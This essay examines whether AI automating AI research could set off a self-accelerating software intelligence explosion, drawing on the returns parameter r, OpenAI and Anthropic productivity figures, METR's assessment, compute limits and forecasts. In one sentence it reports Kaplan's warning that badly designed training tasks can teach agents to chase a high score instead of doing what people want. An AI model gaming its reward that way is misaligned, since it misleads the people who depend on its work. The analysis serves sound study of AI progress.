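*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, builds on a 2025 argument by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. It considers what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the number of computer chips stayed the same. Progress would then have to come from software efficiency, meaning how much useful work a model does with a given amount of computing. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research.

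Whether the feedback loop grows or fades depends mainly on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. The loop grows if r is above 1, because each doubling of research then leads to more than one further doubling, and fades if r is below 1.

Suppose that something doubles research input once, and that each gain in efficiency then goes back into research.

| Round | Doublings added, r = 1.2 | Research input so far | Doublings added, r = 0.7 | Research input so far |
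|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | 1 | 2 times |
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.6 times | 0.7 | 3.2 times |
| 3 | 1.44 | 12 times | 0.49 | 4.6 times |
| 4 | 1.73 | 41 times | 0.34 | 5.8 times |
| 5 | 2.07 | 174 times | 0.24 | 6.8 times |
| Long run | Keeps growing | No limit | Shrinks towards 0 | 10 times |

If r is 0.7, the doublings add up to 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, so research input ends up about ten times as large. That would be a big one-time rise, but after two rounds it would look much like the start of an explosion.

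In the growth formula used for chips and crops, r is λ divided by β. With λ at 1, r is about 5 for chips and about 0.33 for the whole economy, so AI software could plausibly fall on either side of 1. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and r is 1.2, the formula implies that each later doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before. Five doublings would then take about four years, so even a self-reinforcing loop could start slowly. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, and five take about ten years.

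Davidson and Houlden also allow for a limit on how efficient software can become, and for diminishing returns when many agents work in parallel. Their scenario begins only once AI can do all the research. While people still do some steps, doubling the number of agents less than doubles the research input, so the loop is weaker than one would expect from r.

### What the companies measure

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one in May, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent computing a day at public prices.

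An agent workday measures running time, so eight hours spent on a bad idea count as much as eight hours that lead to an improvement. OpenAI also counted experiments, and the number per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company had far more computing power than a year earlier. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because tasks that agents do badly will take up more and more of researchers' time.

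Other figures from the company measure research more directly. Between January and July, agents became more successful at tasks of several lengths. Still, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Fewer researchers asked colleagues for technical help, and one team stopped holding its regular sessions for fixing broken experiments. This evidence is modest, but it shows a delay that agents have removed.

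Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the increase still implies that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. His argument assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, which is doubtful now that code takes so little effort to write, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

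None of these figures comes from a controlled trial, in which people are randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI for each task. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools were much weaker then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is harder to dismiss. METR (2026) considered an Anthropic staff survey weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers.

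### Anthropic's doubled pace

The best outside evidence on the loop is METR's later assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were improving at about twice the old rate. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Figures in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* show that the size of the acceleration depends on how one measures it.

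| Measure | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, before adding the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| Other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic employees' estimates of their own speed | Up to 12 times |

METR gave the employees' estimates very little weight because they came from casual polls and described individuals' speed rather than the company's. It also warned that the index concentrates on tasks with easily checked answers and may overstate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. But some growth rates had recently risen again, so the estimate could be too low.

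Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the removals, saying the details would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

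METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the present speed-up to AI, but thinks other causes mattered a good deal in late 2025. One may be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures of capability and attributed it to these models. A better training method can raise the pace even if people do all of the research.

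If METR is right, AI already speeds up AI research, so one part of the loop works. We can't tell from a doubling of the pace whether r is above 1, because both loops in the table begin with a doubling. METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no obstacle likely to stop progress within 12 months, but it is not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

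### Compute for experiments

Testing a new training idea takes computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit because it didn't count the added computing used for experiments. If agents made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to buy them more computing, and some of the acceleration came from that computing. Counting it reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

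Tadepalli's result doesn't depend on one equation, but he illustrates it with a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

With compute fixed, doubling labour raises the pace of progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. A company would need about 3.5 times as much labour to double the pace, and ten times as many agents would make progress only about 3.5 times as fast.

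A limited supply of compute could stop the feedback loop. If r is 1.2 when labour and compute double together, then doubling labour alone gives 1.2 × 0.55, or 0.66, and the loop fades. More efficient software could offset this by letting the same chips run more experiments. That works for small tests, but researchers may still need a full-sized run to learn whether an idea works in a full-sized model. Much depends on how often the results of small tests hold at full size.

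A critic could also object that the extra computing was a result of AI, since Anthropic would not have bought so much without productive agents. This is a reasonable partial explanation of the past year. But the chips cost money, and a feedback loop that needs more money in every round will stop when funding runs out.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a new model that might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, according to the company's figures, researchers used 59% less computing for training experiments on models of that class, but increased use on other models offset about 85% of the drop. They evidently had other experiments worth running, which suggests that a shortage of computing limited their experiments more than a shortage of ideas did.

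Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence on 4 December that supports both sides. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text during pretraining, its first stage of training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored only 137.

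Kaplan attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and he thinks better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. This supports the loop, because it means models can improve a great deal without much larger training runs. But finding better algorithms still takes experiments, which need compute, and in the same post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

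### Slow feedback, judgement and real problems

Testing an idea about training takes far longer than checking a security flaw, which limits how fast the loop can run but doesn't stop it from growing. If building a new model takes at least two months, however good the agents are, the loop can run at most six times a year. With r at 1.2, six rounds would still multiply research input nearly a thousandfold, so slow feedback is a weak objection unless the delays are much longer or r is lower.

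Research judgement is a more serious limit. OpenAI's staff still choose the priorities, decide which results to pursue and approve new models for use. Only a tiny share of the text its agents produce is high-level planning. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists the company's researchers, although METR saw signs that agents working alone would soon contribute more. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

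Running an agent for longer may not supply the missing judgement. DeBardeleben describes an experiment in which Pal and colleagues ran an idea-generating system for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred, the system kept adding concepts and finding new connections among ideas it already had, but the concepts were no longer moving further from its starting point. At some stage, a fresh start or an experiment would have been more useful than another round.

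DeBardeleben also points out that young scientists learn what deserves a second look by doing routine work. If agents do all of that work, laboratories may run short of people with the judgement to direct the agents just when they need them. The shortage would take years to appear, and it would matter only if agents had not learned to judge for themselves by then.

The last part of the loop, from better AI to better security and science, requires real-world problems. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and software and mathematics have plenty of those. Kaplan warns that badly designed training tasks can teach agents to pursue a high score instead of doing what people want. A model that improves mainly on checkable tasks may help a medical researcher with programming but still have too little information about how patients respond to a drug. Someone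 has to collect that information, because better AI research doesn't produce it.

### Picking the apples

The economist Tom Cunningham, who writes for METR, compares agents to apple-picking robots to explain why they might speed up AI research only for a while. Once the robots have cleared the low branches, adding another achieves little. A company should therefore spend on agents first and then go back to paying people, who work slowly but can reach higher.

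An experiment from March 2026 fits this well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on the code for training a small language model. The agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11% faster. Karpathy considered the improvements real but not groundbreaking. On the scale used for r, an 11% gain is about a seventh of a doubling.

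A public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible allows a comparison between AI agents and people. Starting in May 2024, entrants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes through 77 successive improvements. One human invention, a training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%, and large AI developers have since adopted it. Improvements credited to AI systems cut it by about 1% each and mostly replaced slow pieces of code with standard faster ones. However, people had worked on the contest for nearly two years before agents arrived, so they had already found many of the easy improvements.

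In this model, each new generation of AI brings another burst of progress, as in the search for software flaws, and every human discovery also puts more apples within the agents' reach. People remain worth paying as long as they can do something agents can't. Growth could still speed itself up if the apples picked by one generation were enough to build a generation that reaches much higher, which is the condition that r describes.

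Defenders of the loop can reply that the model assumes people still add something, so it may be of little use for predicting what would happen once agents can do everything. Experiments with today's agents can't settle that question either, because those agents can't do everything. METR's finding of no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic also counts against the model, though outsiders can't see most of the evidence for that finding.

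Its examples are also old by the field's standards. Mathematicians keep a table of the largest known networks for 126 combinations of two limits, one on the number of links from each point and one on the number of steps between any two points. DeBardeleben reports that people had replaced 192 records in 2026 by 7 October, across 80 of the 126 combinations. Those 80 averaged more than two new records each, so one improvement did not exhaust the easy gains. The table's history is incomplete, and nobody has shown that AI caused the burst. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is a stronger counterexample because it was much harder than an easy gain, but a mathematician chose the approach.

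### What forecasters expect

People who forecast AI's progress have answered quite different questions, and some answered before the most relevant results of 2026.

| Forecaster | When | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of experts (median) | April and May 2026 | When will AI beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation? | 2050 |
| Panel of superforecasters (median) | April and May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
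| OpenAI | September 2026 | When will it have an automated AI researcher? | March 2028 (a target) |
| Benjamin Todd | By November 2026 | When will Claude lead Anthropic's research? | Mid-2027 |
| Benjamin Todd | By November 2026 | When will AI do nearly all of that research? | Plausibly the end of 2027 |

The two panels come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Both groups gave dates on the assumption that the milestone comes this century. The milestone is also far broader than the loop requires, since AI could automate its own research long before it could beat the best lawyers and architects. A respondent could consistently expect automated AI research in 2028 and the milestone in 2047.

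The panel answered before OpenAI published its figures for agent workdays, before METR assessed Anthropic and before agents solved the famous mathematical problems in late summer and autumn. Some members might now give earlier dates. Specialists have also underestimated the speed of AI research. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed it up by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for October.

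OpenAI's date is a goal the company set for itself. It had already announced an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and judged by its own measurements that it had met that goal. Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data, which includes the effect of any computing the company bought along the way. If Tadepalli is right that extra computing explains much of the acceleration, Todd's dates depend partly on Anthropic continuing to buy it at the same pace.
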